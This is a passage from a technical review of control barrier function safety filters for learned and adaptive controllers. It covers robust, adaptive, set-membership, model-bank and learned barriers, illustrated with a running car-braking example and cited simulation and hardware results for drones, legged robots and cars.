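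*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case of a bad model in simulation. Its supervisor uses a model learned from data, with a margin for the model's error. On a cart that balances a pole, the model error was small, and the lowest value of h in each training episode rose above zero within the first 20,000 steps. On two legged robots with a speed limit, the lowest value stayed near −7.8 on one and −18.8 on the other throughout training. The supervisor ran the whole time but never enforced the speed limit. The researchers conclude that the model error was so large that the constraint no longer restricted the commands.

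### Safe but stuck

Even when every assumption holds, a supervisor can change where the system ends up. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies nominal controllers that, without a supervisor, would bring the system to the goal from any starting point. With a supervisor, the system can instead come to rest in the wrong place, cycle forever, or drift away without limit.

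The unwanted resting points lie only on the edge of the safe set. While the supervisor is correcting the command, it holds ḣ at exactly −αh, and a system at rest has ḣ = 0, so h must be zero too. For a robot that moves at exactly the velocity it is commanded, and a supervisor that weights corrections in all directions equally, these are the points on the edge where the nominal command points straight out of the safe set, such as the point on the long wall nearest the goal.

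Changing the nominal controller moves these points, but Mestres and colleagues prove that changing α or describing the same safe set with a different h does not. A retrained controller can therefore get stuck in places where its predecessor didn't, although it can't leave the safe set.

Some of these unwanted resting points are unavoidable. For systems with two state variables and a bounded unsafe region, such as a single obstacle, the number of them is odd, so there is always at least one. If there is exactly one, it is a saddle point, and a small push is enough to move a robot away from it. If there are more, some can be stable. Mestres and colleagues also give an example with a non-convex unsafe region where stable ones exist for every nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal, so retraining the controller would not remove them.

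A robot stuck against a wall mostly wastes time, but a car that stops permanently in a motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it. A barrier function for the lorry ahead doesn't account for that traffic.

Chen and colleagues propose to tune the controller and the supervisor together. They start with a nominal controller, simulate the supervised system from 512 random starting points, and score each run by how far the system is from the goal during the run and at the end. An optimiser adjusts the controller's gains, along with α and the weights that determine which safe command counts as closest. The method keeps the nominal controller stable at every step of the optimisation, so engineers can stop at any time and still have a usable controller.

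The researchers tested the method on a simulated point robot in the plane. Inside a disc-shaped safe set, the initial system had two unwanted resting places, one of them stable. After tuning, the researchers saw none. With one circular obstacle, tuning removed the stable resting place, and the paths suggested that a single unstable one remained, which is the best the theory allows. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the initial system had three stable resting places and one unstable one. After tuning, all that remained were unstable, and every sampled run reached the goal.

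These examples are small, and the method so far covers only linear systems with linear controllers, which excludes neural networks. The method also changes the supervisor, so engineers who retuned α after every retraining would have to recheck how much delay and sampling error the supervisor could tolerate. They would then lose part of the benefit of a fixed supervisor.

### Learners that rely on the supervisor

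Another way to improve the match is to run the supervisor while the controller learns. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, flew a small Crazyflie drone along a reference path with a predictive filter correcting the controller's commands. A controller trained without the filter followed the path poorly because its commands and the filter's corrections interfered with each other. A controller trained with the filter and penalized for each correction flew more smoothly and followed the path better. Filtering during training also prevents crashes while the controller is still bad, which matters if the training happens on real hardware.

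Training with the supervisor on does little to discourage dangerous commands, because they cause no harm. The controller may then come to depend on the supervisor for safety.

Yang and colleagues tested controllers with and without a barrier function supervisor on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random test environments. A controller trained with the supervisor succeeded in 98.8% of them with the supervisor on and in 38.7% with it off. A controller trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4%, so training with the supervisor made the robot perform worse on its own than training without protection. Adding a penalty for unsafe commands to training with the supervisor raised the success rate with the supervisor off to 92.7%. Training with the penalty alone gave 91.9%, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

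Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, had also studied, on a larger scale, whether learners come to depend on run-time assurance. They trained 880 controllers, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and tested them with and without it. Controllers for a pendulum never came to depend on it. In simulated spacecraft docking, where the supervisor was a Simplex design that simulates its fallback, only some did, depending on the random seed.

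| Task | Penalty in training | Success with supervisor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot among obstacles | No | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Point robot among obstacles | Yes | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

A penalty made dependence less likely in both studies, but the two-dimensional docking results show that it isn't a reliable cure.

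Within the limits of the proof, a controller's dependence on its supervisor is no problem if the supervisor stays on, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out. On the wet road, however, the supervisor is on but wrong, and a controller that has learned to leave the braking to it has not learned to brake cautiously itself, so both layers of protection fail together.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, remove the supervisor after training. Their Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed steps 0.3 metres high without it, while a controller trained without the barrier function terms stumbled on the same steps. Removing the supervisor avoids the problem of noisy state estimates, but it also removes the safety guarantee, leaving good test results as the evidence that the learned controller is safe.

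Papers differ on how closely a learned controller must be matched to its supervisor, or safety filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the controller learns to work with that filter and avoid needless overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can learn to perform as well as the safety constraints allow without any knowledge of the filter. These claims are compatible because the proof concerns performance as training continues indefinitely, and real training stops much earlier. If the first claim is right, engineers who replace a filter may have to retrain the controller.

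### Training through the supervisor

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) makes the supervisor's correction part of the learning calculation. The robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 that has to cross a space full of obstacles. The learned controller sets its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate ten times a second, and a separate frozen controller moves the legs.

The supervisor uses a backup barrier function. The robot's laser scanner returns up to 120 obstacle points, and the fallback manoeuvre is to reduce the commanded motion gradually to zero. At each cycle, the supervisor predicts this manoeuvre over four seconds and checks the clearance to every point at 20 moments, giving up to 2,400 conditions. A smooth approximation of the minimum combines these and a few others into one barrier function, so a short formula gives the corrected command. On a graphics card, the whole computation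 took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 milliseconds for a solver that handled every condition separately. For a hundred robots at once, as in simulated training, it still took 2.5 milliseconds, while the solver took 2.5 seconds.

During training, the algorithm estimates how the expected reward would change if the controller changed its command slightly. When the supervisor is correcting the command, it cancels part of any such change. SAFTER includes the derivative of the correction formula in the estimate, which then counts only the part of the change that reaches the robot.

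On the five simulated maps used for training, the controller succeeded in 99.7% of runs with the supervisor on and 95.1% with it off, so it depended on the supervisor much less than the point robot that trained behind a supervisor without a penalty. Cinun and Hu then froze the controller and tested it on three new maps with the supervisor on. The low-shift map had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium-shift map had narrower passages, and the high-shift map had even tighter gaps and obstacles of different sizes and shapes. The table gives the success rate over 500 runs on each map.

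| Version | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a supervisor | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Supervisor that checks only the current state | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| SAFTER without the derivative of the correction | 89.8 | 41.6 | 6.2 |
| SAFTER without a penalty for corrections | 95.6 | 94.4 | 76.2 |

A version with the same merged barrier but a numerical solver scored 99.4, 75.0 and 67.4, so most of the gain over the current-state supervisor seems to come from predicting the fallback. On the real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one layout and 23 of 30 on another. The best competing method on each layout succeeded in 19 and 5 trials, respectively.

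Penalizing corrections helped on the low-shift map and hurt on the other two. A controller that learns to avoid the supervisor's interventions on familiar maps may not be the best for unfamiliar maps, where it needs more intervention.

The controller was frozen in these experiments, so they test distribution shift and give no direct evidence about in-service learning. They do show how much a robot's actual record can differ from what a theorem guarantees. Cinun and Hu prove that their supervisor keeps the modelled robot safe whatever the controller commands, but SAFTER failed in 38.6% of runs on the high-shift map, by hitting an obstacle, touching the boundary wall or falling over. They are clear about the theorem's limits. It assumes continuous correction, but the supervisor acts ten times a second and checks the fallback manoeuvre only every 0.2 seconds. The theorem also treats the robot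 as a simple moving shape that follows its speed commands, and it doesn't cover obstacles hidden from the scanner, moving obstacles or arbitrary sensor noise.

SAFTER and the version without the derivative ran behind the same supervisor and differed only in how the controller was trained. On the high-shift map, SAFTER failed in 38.6% of runs and the other version in 93.8%. If the theorem's assumptions had held throughout, neither controller could have driven the robot into an obstacle that the scanner had detected, however badly it was trained. SAFTER took wider detours, which probably kept the robot out of the tight spots where the assumptions fail. If a controller learns in service, an update could remove such habits and raise the accident rate, even though the proof would still be valid.

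## How can the supervisor cope with a plant that is uncertain or changing?

The supervisor on the wet road failed because it treated one number, the braking limit, as exact. A supervisor can instead work with a range of values and narrow the range as measurements come in. The methods in this section all assume that the engineers know the form of the plant's equations. What they lack is some of the numbers in them, or the exact size of a disturbance such as wind. (Supervisors that learn parts of the equations with neural or statistical models come later.)

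Let λ be the car's brake effectiveness, the fraction of the commanded braking that it gets. With a nominal braking limit of 5 m/s², the car needs 40/λ metres to stop from 20 m/s. That is 40 metres with perfect brakes (λ = 1) and 57.1 metres on the wet road, where λ was 0.7.

### Preparing for the worst case

A robust barrier function has to work for every value in the range. Abate and colleagues write the unknown as w, which can take any value in a bounded set W, and require that at each safe state a single command u satisfies

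L_f h(x, w) + L_g h(x, w)u ≥ −αh(x) for every w in W

The supervisor can't measure w, so it must choose a command that is safe for every w in W. If such a command exists at every safe state, the safe set stays forward invariant however w varies within W, even if w changes suddenly.

Suppose the engineers know only that λ lies between 0.6 and 1. The worst case is 0.6, so the supervisor must allow 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the barrier becomes h = d − v²/6. The limit on the command keeps its old form, a ≤ b(αh/v − 1), but h is now smaller at any given distance and speed. With α = 1 per second, the supervisor starts to override a steady 20 m/s at 86.7 metres instead of 60. At 50 metres from the lorry it allows the car at most 17.3 m/s, compared with 22.4 m/s if it could count on perfect brakes. These tighter limits apply even on dry days, when the brakes are fine.

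The worst case can also take a lot of computation to find, because the condition covers infinitely many values of w. If w enters the equations linearly and each of its components has its own range, checking the corners of W is enough, but with ten components there are already 1,024 corners. Abate and colleagues give a construction for safe sets with flat faces that needs only one constraint per face, however many disturbances there are. It also works with a box of possible states in place of an exact measurement, so the guarantee can still hold when a speed sensor is slightly wrong, provided that the engineers can bound the error.

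### Allowing a slightly larger set

Input-to-state safety asks for less. A disturbance may push the system out of the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and disappears when there is none. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, consider a disturbance μ that adds to the command. Their condition asks for a command u with

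L_f h + L_g h(u + μ) ≥ −αh − ι(|μ|)

where ι is zero for no disturbance and grows with its size. The barrier condition therefore becomes looser as the disturbance gets larger.

They also show how to build such a controller by adding (L_g h)ᵀ to the command of one that satisfies the ordinary barrier condition. The extra term pushes h up at a rate of |L_g h|², while the disturbance can push it down at a rate of at most |L_g h||μ|. Together they change h at a rate that is never below −|μ|²/4, whatever the value of L_g h. A system that starts in the safe set therefore keeps h at or above −|μ|²/(4α).

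The wet road reduces the car's full braking by 1.5 m/s², so we take that as the disturbance. With the extra term and α = 1, h can't fall below −0.56 metres. Without the term, the same calculation guarantees only that h won't fall below −6 metres at 20 m/s. A designer who can accept the known overshoot moves the edge of the safe set 0.56 metres further from the lorry.

The extra term suits this car badly. L_g h is −v/b, which doesn't depend on the distance to the lorry, so the recipe adds 4 m/s² of braking at 20 m/s even if the lorry is a kilometre away. At the edge of the safe set, where the car already needs full braking, the total comes to 9 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) introduces a version that designers can tune, but tuning can't increase the car's maximum braking. The designer would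 have to keep some braking in reserve by calculating the stopping distance as if the brakes were weaker, which is the robust approach again.

### Adapting an estimate

Adaptive barrier functions replace the fixed worst case with an estimate that the supervisor adjusts during operation. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, start from a plant of the form

ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

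where θ is a constant that nobody knows and F(x) says how it affects the motion. The supervisor keeps an estimate θ̂. For a single unknown, and a barrier function that doesn't itself depend on θ, the method has two parts. The update law is

dθ̂/dt = −γ(∂h/∂x)F(x)

where γ, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of adjustment. The barrier condition is

L_f h + (∂h/∂x)F(x)θ̂ + (L_g h)u ≥ 0

It uses the estimate as if it were the true value, and it has zero on the right-hand side instead of −αh.

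A drone beside a wall shows how the two parts work together. Let x be its distance from the wall, u its commanded speed away from the wall, and θ the speed at which a steady wind pushes it towards the wall, so that ẋ = u − θ. With h = x, the update law increases the estimate θ̂ at the rate γ, and the condition requires u ≥ θ̂. Suppose the wind is 1 m/s, the estimate starts at zero, and γ is 0.5 m/s². If u is only as large as the supervisor requires, the drone starts drifting towards the wall at 1 m/s. The drift slows as the estimate rises and stops after two seconds, when the estimate reaches 1 m/s and the drone is 1 metre closer to the wall.

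In general the loss is the square of the initial error divided by 2γ. The drone is safe if it starts with at least that much room, and this is where Taylor and Ames's lower limit on the gain comes from. If the initial error is at most c, they require γ ≥ c²/(2h(0)). Their proof follows the quantity

H = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

The update law exactly cancels the effect of the unknown error on H, so H never decreases. If H starts at zero or above, h also stays at zero or above.

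The update law doesn't compare a prediction with a measurement. The drone's wind estimate climbs at a constant rate whatever the wind does. It passes 1 m/s and keeps going, and the drone has to retreat from the wall faster and faster. The estimate rises quickly enough to prevent a collision, but it isn't a good guess at the wind. Taylor and Ames say that the estimates need not converge to the true values, or even stay bounded.

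The zero on the right-hand side also means that a car could never use up any of its spare distance, as with the control barrier functions of 2007. Restoring −αh would not fix this safely, because the proof needs a limit on how fast H falls, and the supervisor can't compute H without knowing θ. Since h is larger than H, a limit based on h lets H fall too fast. Taylor and Ames show this with a system that has one state variable, which must stay between −1 and 1. With the relaxed condition, the state and the estimation error settle into a cycle that repeatedly takes the state outside those limits, from every starting point that the theory would allow.

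They work around the problem by making the barrier function flat except near the edge of the safe set. Where it is flat, the supervisor neither restricts the command nor updates the estimate. They tested this in a cruise control simulation with the 1.8-second gap rule and three unknown friction coefficients. The initial estimates were ten times too high, which is dangerous because the supervisor then overestimates how much friction will slow the car. The supervisor still kept the gap. But in the version that combined safety with adaptive speed tracking, the limits on engine and brake force were soft constraints, so the controller could command more braking than a real car can produce.

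### A margin for the remaining error

Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) found in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that the flattened barrier causes chattering. The supervisor does nothing outside a narrow zone near the edge, so the wind blows the drone into the zone. There, the supervisor compensates for the wind using an estimate that has grown too large, so it pushes the drone back out. This cycle repeats at high frequency.

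Their own method brings back the −αh term safely. It requires the engineers to know a range for θ, and hence the largest possible error in the estimate, ϑ. The barrier condition becomes

L_f h + (∂h/∂x)F(x)θ̂ + (L_g h)u ≥ −α(h − ϑ²/(2γ))

The supervisor can compute everything in this inequality. ϑ is at least as large as the true error, so the bracket never exceeds H and the rule never lets H fall too fast. However, the system must stay in a smaller safe set, where h is at least ϑ²/(2γ). If the wind could be anything from 0 to 1 m/s and γ is 0.5, the drone must stay at least 1 metre from the wall. It can approach that 1-metre line freely, which the original adaptive barrier did not allow.

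Raising γ to 5 cuts the margin to 10 centimetres, but very fast adaptation can make a control loop unstable. Lopez and colleagues prefer to shrink the margin by learning more about the plant, which reduces ϑ.

### Narrowing the range with measurements

Set-membership identification starts with a range of possible parameter values. After each measurement, the supervisor discards the values that could not have produced the observed motion, given a limit on the measurement error. The remaining values always include the true one if it was in the original range and never changes, and if the error limit is correct.

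Suppose the car brakes at a commanded 2 m/s² and measures a deceleration of 1.43 m/s², with an error of at most 0.07. The true deceleration is then between 1.36 and 1.50, so λ is between 0.68 and 0.75. The supervisor can raise its worst-case λ from 0.6 to 0.68. At 20 m/s, this reduces the stopping distance it allows from 66.7 to 58.8 metres, compared with the 57.1 metres the car actually needs.

Unlike the sudden correction of b on the wet road, an update that only shrinks the range can't push h below zero, because it can only improve the worst case and so raise h. Lopez and colleagues prove the matching result for their method, that a safe system stays safe while the error bound shrinks and that the smaller safe set grows towards the original.

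They simulated an aircraft pulling up into a half loop with a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second and two unknown aerodynamic coefficients. Without identification, their supervisor was about as cautious as the flattened adaptive barrier, though it did not chatter. With identification, the aircraft used 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate, and the ranges for the two coefficients narrowed by 63.0% and 90.5%.

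This method doesn't cover unknown brake effectiveness, which multiplies the command, because Lopez and colleagues assume that the command's effect is known. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) allows unknown parameters both in the terms that multiply the command and in those that don't. It combines set-membership identification with a robust barrier, as the braking example does. In simple cases, a robust barrier may be the better choice even where Lopez and colleagues' method applies. For winds of up to 1 m/s, it requires the drone to fly away from the wall at 1 − αx or more, with no additional margin and no estimate to adapt. A designer who already has a trustworthy range for the unknown parameter may gain little from adapting an estimate inside it.

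### Ice

The car now drives onto ice, and λ drops to 0.3. The car needs 133 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but the supervisor still allows only 58.8 metres because it has ruled out every λ below 0.68. If the lorry is 60 metres ahead, the car will hit it at 14.8 m/s (53 km/h) even if it brakes fully from that moment.

The supervisor detects the problem the next time the car brakes. A commanded 2 m/s² now produces 0.6, which implies a λ between about 0.27 and 0.34. No value fits both this measurement and the earlier ones, so the range is empty. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its assumptions rule it out. Going back to the original range doesn't help, because 0.3 was never in it. If the supervisor switches to a range that includes 0.3, h drops far below zero, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

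A small change can be harder to spot than a large one. Suppose λ falls from 0.70 to 0.66 as the brakes warm up. The next measurement gives a range of 0.625 to 0.695, which overlaps with the old one. The supervisor keeps the overlap, 0.68 to 0.695, which is narrower than the old range and no longer contains the true value.

| Situation | True λ | Range used by the supervisor | Distance it allows from 20 m/s (m) | Distance the car needs (m) |
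|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road, before any measurement | 0.70 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| Wet road, after braking once | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.75 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Warm brakes | 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.695 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| Ice | 0.30 | 0.68 to 0.75 | 58.8 | 133.3 |

All of this relies on the assumption that the parameters are constant, which designers can relax if they know how fast a parameter can change. If λ can fall by at most 0.01 per second, the supervisor lowers its lower bound by that much every second until the next measurement, so after eight seconds without braking the bound is back to 0.60. This would deal with brakes that warm up slowly. Designers must also account for the gradual fall in h as the range widens, which the proof for shrinking ranges doesn't cover.

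There is no such limit on how fast grip can change when a car reaches ice. A method that learns only from the car's own motion can't detect ice before the car reaches it, and by then it may be too late to stop. To stay safe, the supervisor would have to always leave 133 metres for stopping, or get warning in time from another source, such as a camera or a thermometer.

### Learning requires bold commands

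The car can get information about its brakes only by using them, and gentle braking may not narrow the range of λ. If it had commanded 0.2 m/s² instead of 2, the same measurement error of 0.07 would have left λ anywhere between 0.35 and 1.05, which is no better than the original range.

Control engineers call the requirement for enough informative data persistent excitation. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters in the equations. The signals are persistently exciting if there are fixed positive numbers T and κ such that, starting from any time t,

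∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ κI, with the integral running from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. With one unknown, this says that the signal must carry a minimum amount of energy in every window of length T. With several, the signals must also vary independently. Suppose that the car always brakes at exactly 2 m/s² and slows at 1.4. This could mean brakes with an effectiveness of 0.7 on a flat road, or 0.8 on a slope that pulls the car forward at 0.2 m/s². Only braking with a different force can separate the two explanations.

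In a second simulation, Lopez and colleagues had the aircraft follow a gentle up-and-down path instead of a half loop. The ranges for the two coefficients narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3%. They attribute the difference to the path not exciting the pitch rate enough relative to the lift.

A supervisor can make this problem worse because it removes the most extreme commands, which are often the most informative. In the example of the van close behind the car, the barrier permitted at most 2 m/s² of braking. If the controller tries to brake briefly at 4 m/s² to learn about the road, the supervisor cuts the braking to 2 m/s², and the resulting range for λ is twice as wide. If the van is closer still and the limit is 0.2 m/s², the test is useless. The effect can reinforce itself, because a wide range leads to large margins, which keep the machine away from the demanding manoeuvres needed to narrow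 the range. The machine remains safe, but its margins may never shrink.

The supervisor's corrections can also cause an adaptive controller to adapt incorrectly. When the supervisor holds an aircraft back from its target, the tracking error grows, and the controller may keep adjusting its parameters as if its model were wrong. Lopez and colleagues recommend pausing the controller's adaptation whenever the safety constraint is active.

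### A buffer based on tracking error

In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) avoid the need for persistent excitation. Their supervisor directly measures how far the plant is from its commanded behavior, and doesn't need to find the true parameters.

Their system simulates an ideal version of the plant, called a reference model, alongside the real one. An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters to make the real plant follow the reference model, and standard theory shows that the difference between them, e, shrinks to zero even if the parameter estimates stay wrong. The barrier condition applies to the reference model, with an extra buffer Δ:

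ḣ(x_m) ≥ −αh(x_m) + δ + Δ

Here x_m is the state of the reference model and δ is a small constant. The formula for Δ combines the size of e with the fastest rate at which it could grow given the remaining parameter uncertainty, and divides the result by 2h(x_m). The buffer is therefore larger when the reference model is close to the edge of the safe set and smaller when it is far away. It is meant to keep h(x_m) at least as large as the difference between h(x) and h(x_m). For example, if the real robot could be 20 centimetres closer to a pillar than the simulated one, the simulated robot keeps at least 20 centimetres away from the pillar. As the real robot comes to match the simulated one, Δ vanishes and only δ remains, which the designer can make as small as desired.

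Here, the supervisor corrects the reference signal that enters the adaptive controller, rather than the command sent to the actuators, so the safety proof includes the adaptive controller and its update law. Engineers could let a neural network choose the reference signal, because the theorem holds for any bounded reference, but they would need a new proof to replace the adaptive controller.

The buffer works only if the engineers know how strongly the command acts. For an unknown such as brake effectiveness, Fisher and colleagues propose a different design, the error-based safety filter. Far from the edge of the safe set, the filter assumes the adaptive controller has worked. Close to the edge, it requires a reference signal that is safe for every parameter value in the known range, as a robust barrier would. In between, it blends the two, and the blending zone narrows as the tracking error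 shrinks.

They tested both designs in a simulation of a small mass attached to a spring and a damper. The target path ran into a round pillar and stopped inside it, so the supervisor had to intervene. The stiffness and damping were unknown in the first test, and the mass was also unknown in the second. The adaptive barrier of Taylor and Ames and the robust adaptive barrier both kept the mass safe, but how far it stayed from the pillar depended on how wide the parameter ranges were. Of the new designs, the buffer let the mass come much closer, and the filter let it come closer still. Set-membership identification made the robust adaptive barrier much less cautious, but the new designs were still less cautious than it was.

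The filter's reference signal jittered because the controller ran at 100 cycles per second and the blend could swing from one extreme to the other within a single cycle. Fisher and colleagues leave better tuning methods to future work. They ran no hardware tests. Their proofs assume constant parameters, full state measurement, a single safety constraint, and a plant whose nonlinear terms can be canceled by feedback.

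Of the open problems listed, limited actuator strength matters most for the car. The proofs assume that the controller can command as much force as it needs. With unlimited braking force, a wet road would hardly matter, because the controller could make up for an effectiveness of 0.7 by braking harder. The car in the example crashes because even full braking isn't enough.

### A bank of models with a short memory

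The methods so far assume that the parameters are constant, or leave room for every value from the start. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, address abrupt change directly. (The name stands for look-back adaptive control barrier functions.) Their supervisor stores a large bank of possible models, each with different values for quantities such as wind, payload and friction. At each cycle it does three things:

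- It checks how well every model would have predicted the last few measured movements, and adds up each model's errors over this short window.
- It keeps the model with the lowest total and any others within a chosen tolerance of it.
- It sends the command closest to the nominal one that satisfies the barrier condition for every model it has kept.

The supervisor uses only the best model when the tolerance is zero, and it keeps the whole bank and behaves like a robust barrier when the tolerance is very large. Measurements from before a change drop out of the window within a few cycles, so the supervisor can return to models it recently rejected. A range that only shrinks can't readmit values it has excluded. The models can also be nonlinear in their parameters, as tyre models are.

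The safety theorem requires that, at every step, the bank contains a model that is no more optimistic about safety than the truth, the tolerance is large enough to keep that model, and the program has a solution. For barriers that need layers, such as those based on distance alone, the change itself must also not make an intermediate function negative. The supervisor can't check whether the tolerance is large enough while it runs, because it doesn't know which model is the safe one. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the tolerance by experiment. They leave to future work how to guarantee a good enough bank and a solvable program, and how to adjust the tolerance during operation.

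In simulation, a drone had to descend through five gates. The wind reversed without warning three times, and an unknown payload made the drone 30% heavier. The bank held 11,341 models, and the window covered a tenth of a second. Each method controlled the drone from the same 26 random starting points.

| Supervisor | Runs without a collision (%) | Runs that reached the goal (%) | Runs that did both (%) |
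|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters supplied | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LBA-CBF | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust adaptive barrier | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| Fast adaptive force estimate (L1) | 69 | 92 | 62 |
| Disturbance observer | 62 | 100 | 62 |
| Robust barrier | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed model | 46 | 0 | 0 |

The robust barrier is an extreme example of the drawbacks of planning for the worst case. It had a perfect safety record, but it made the drone climb out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and never come back. The robust adaptive barrier did much better, but the squared size of its corrections to the commands was about nine times that of LBA-CBF's.

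The comparison favours LBA-CBF in one respect. Its bank included the payload, which changes how strongly the rotors accelerate the drone, while the three adaptive competitors treated everything unknown as an additional force. All the competitors' collisions came after their programs had no solution near an obstacle and the software passed on the nominal command, so a better fallback might have prevented some of them.

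A larger tolerance gave more clearance from obstacles. In tests on the original and slightly altered courses, the median closest approach was 16.7 centimetres with a tolerance of zero, 21.0 with a tolerance of 0.01, and 26.7 with 0.05.

AL-Sunni and colleagues also tested the method on real machines. A Crazyflie drone with a bank of 250,000 models hovered next to an obstacle while a fan blew it towards the obstacle. With a fixed model, the drone crashed after about eight seconds. With LBA-CBF, it hovered for more than twice as long and stayed in the safe set. The drone also flew past the obstacle eight times with each method. It stayed safe on every flight with LBA-CBF, but crossed the boundary on six with the fixed model. LBA-CBF also coped with a payload swinging on a rope, and with the sudden change when the rope was cut. On an F1TENTH, a small self-driving race car, LBA-CBF provided the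 tyre model for a predictive controller. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber ones. With a fixed model, it crashed on both types of tyre.

These trials are few, and they compare the method only with a fixed model. They show that the bank can adapt quickly on real hardware. But the tolerance was zero throughout, so the supervisor relied on a single best model, and the trials don't test the protection that comes from keeping several.

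On the icy road, a supervisor whose bank includes λ = 0.3 could identify the ice after a tenth of a second of braking, when the car has travelled 2 metres. If the lorry is 60 metres away, the program then has no solution, and the theorem no longer applies. The supervisor can't identify the ice before the car brakes, because every value of λ predicts the motion of a coasting car equally well. With a large enough tolerance, it keeps all the models and allows 133 metres for stopping whenever the car hasn't braked for a tenth of a second, even on a dry road. If the tolerance is zero, its choice of model depends on measurement noise.

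## Can the supervisor itself learn?

The supervisors described so far depend on engineers who can write down the form of the plant's equations, even if some parameter values are unknown. That is hard for gusts around a building, and harder still for sweets sliding out of an open bag. A supervisor can instead use data to learn the plant model, the barrier function, or the margin it leaves for its own errors. The guarantee then depends on how good the learned estimate is.

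### Learning the plant with a Gaussian process

In the example of the drone beside a wall, the wind was a single unknown number. Suppose instead that it varies with the distance x from the wall, and that nobody has a formula for it. Then ẋ = u − θ(x), where u is the commanded speed away from the wall and θ(x) is the wind towards it.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer first chooses a typical size for the wind and a length scale, the distance over which it changes noticeably. Each measurement then updates the distribution. At every x, it gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured positions and large elsewhere. With h = x, the supervisor requires

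u ≥ μ(x) + βσ(x) − αx

where β is the number of standard deviations it allows for.

Let the typical size be 0.5 m/s, the length scale 1 metre and the measurement noise 0.1 m/s. The drone has measured the wind once, 2 metres from the wall, and got 0.8 m/s. The wind estimate there is 0.77 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s. At 1 metre, where the drone has never been, the estimate is 0.47 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.40 m/s. With β = 3 and α = 1 per second, the supervisor allows for a wind of 1.06 m/s at 2 metres and 1.67 m/s at 1 metre. It therefore lets the drone fly towards the wall at a commanded speed of up to 0.94 m/s at 2 metres, but would make it back away at 0.67 m/s or more at 1 metre. To get closer, the drone has to measure the wind as it approaches.

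There are theorems that supply a value of β for which the band μ ± βσ contains the true function at every position and after every measurement, with probability at least 1 − p. If the band does contain it, the usual barrier argument applies, and the drone stays safe for the whole flight. This is a strong statement, because a single probability covers the entire run. It rests on three assumptions:

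- The wind belongs to the class of functions that the designer's choices describe, and the engineers know a limit on its size and roughness within that class.
- The measurement noise is limited in a known way.
- The wind at each position does not change with time.

The first assumption is hard to check, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow jet of air between two of them. The theoretical β is often too large to be practical, so designers pick a value such as 2 or 3, which the theorem doesn't cover. The third assumption fails if the wind turns, just as the shrinking parameter range failed when the brakes warmed up. The standard deviation stays small wherever the drone measured the old wind, so the supervisor leaves a narrow margin around a wrong estimate. Designers can discard old measurements, but this widens the margins.

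Computation also limits the method. Doubling the amount of data makes the exact formulas take about eight times as long to compute. If the unknown function multiplies the command, as it does when brakes are weak, σ also depends on the command. The quadratic program then becomes a harder optimisation problem, which may have no solution where data are scarce.

### Learning the barrier function

A neural network can also represent h itself. During training, an algorithm samples many states and penalises the network when h is positive at a dangerous state, when h is negative at a state that should count as safe, and when no available command satisfies the barrier condition at a safe state.

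A low penalty on the samples doesn't prove that the barrier is valid everywhere, so designers verify the trained network. Many networks consist of units that either pass their input on or output zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. A solver can search the linear pieces for a state where h is positive but no command satisfies the condition. If it finds one, the designers add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that no such state exists, the barrier is valid. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, so this method works best for small networks and simple plants.

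A cruder method checks the condition on a grid and uses a limit on how steeply the network can change between grid points. Like the grids for reachability, it is impractical for a drone's twelve variables.

A verified neural barrier gives the same guarantee as one derived by hand. The guarantee covers every state in the verified region and every nominal command, as long as the plant obeys the equations that the solver used. But the proof applies only to the weights that were verified, so if the supervisor retrains the network in service, the guarantee lapses until a solver has verified the new weights. A regulator may also question whether the retrained version is still the approved product. The new h may be negative at the machine's current state, as happened when the supervisor corrected the braking limit b.

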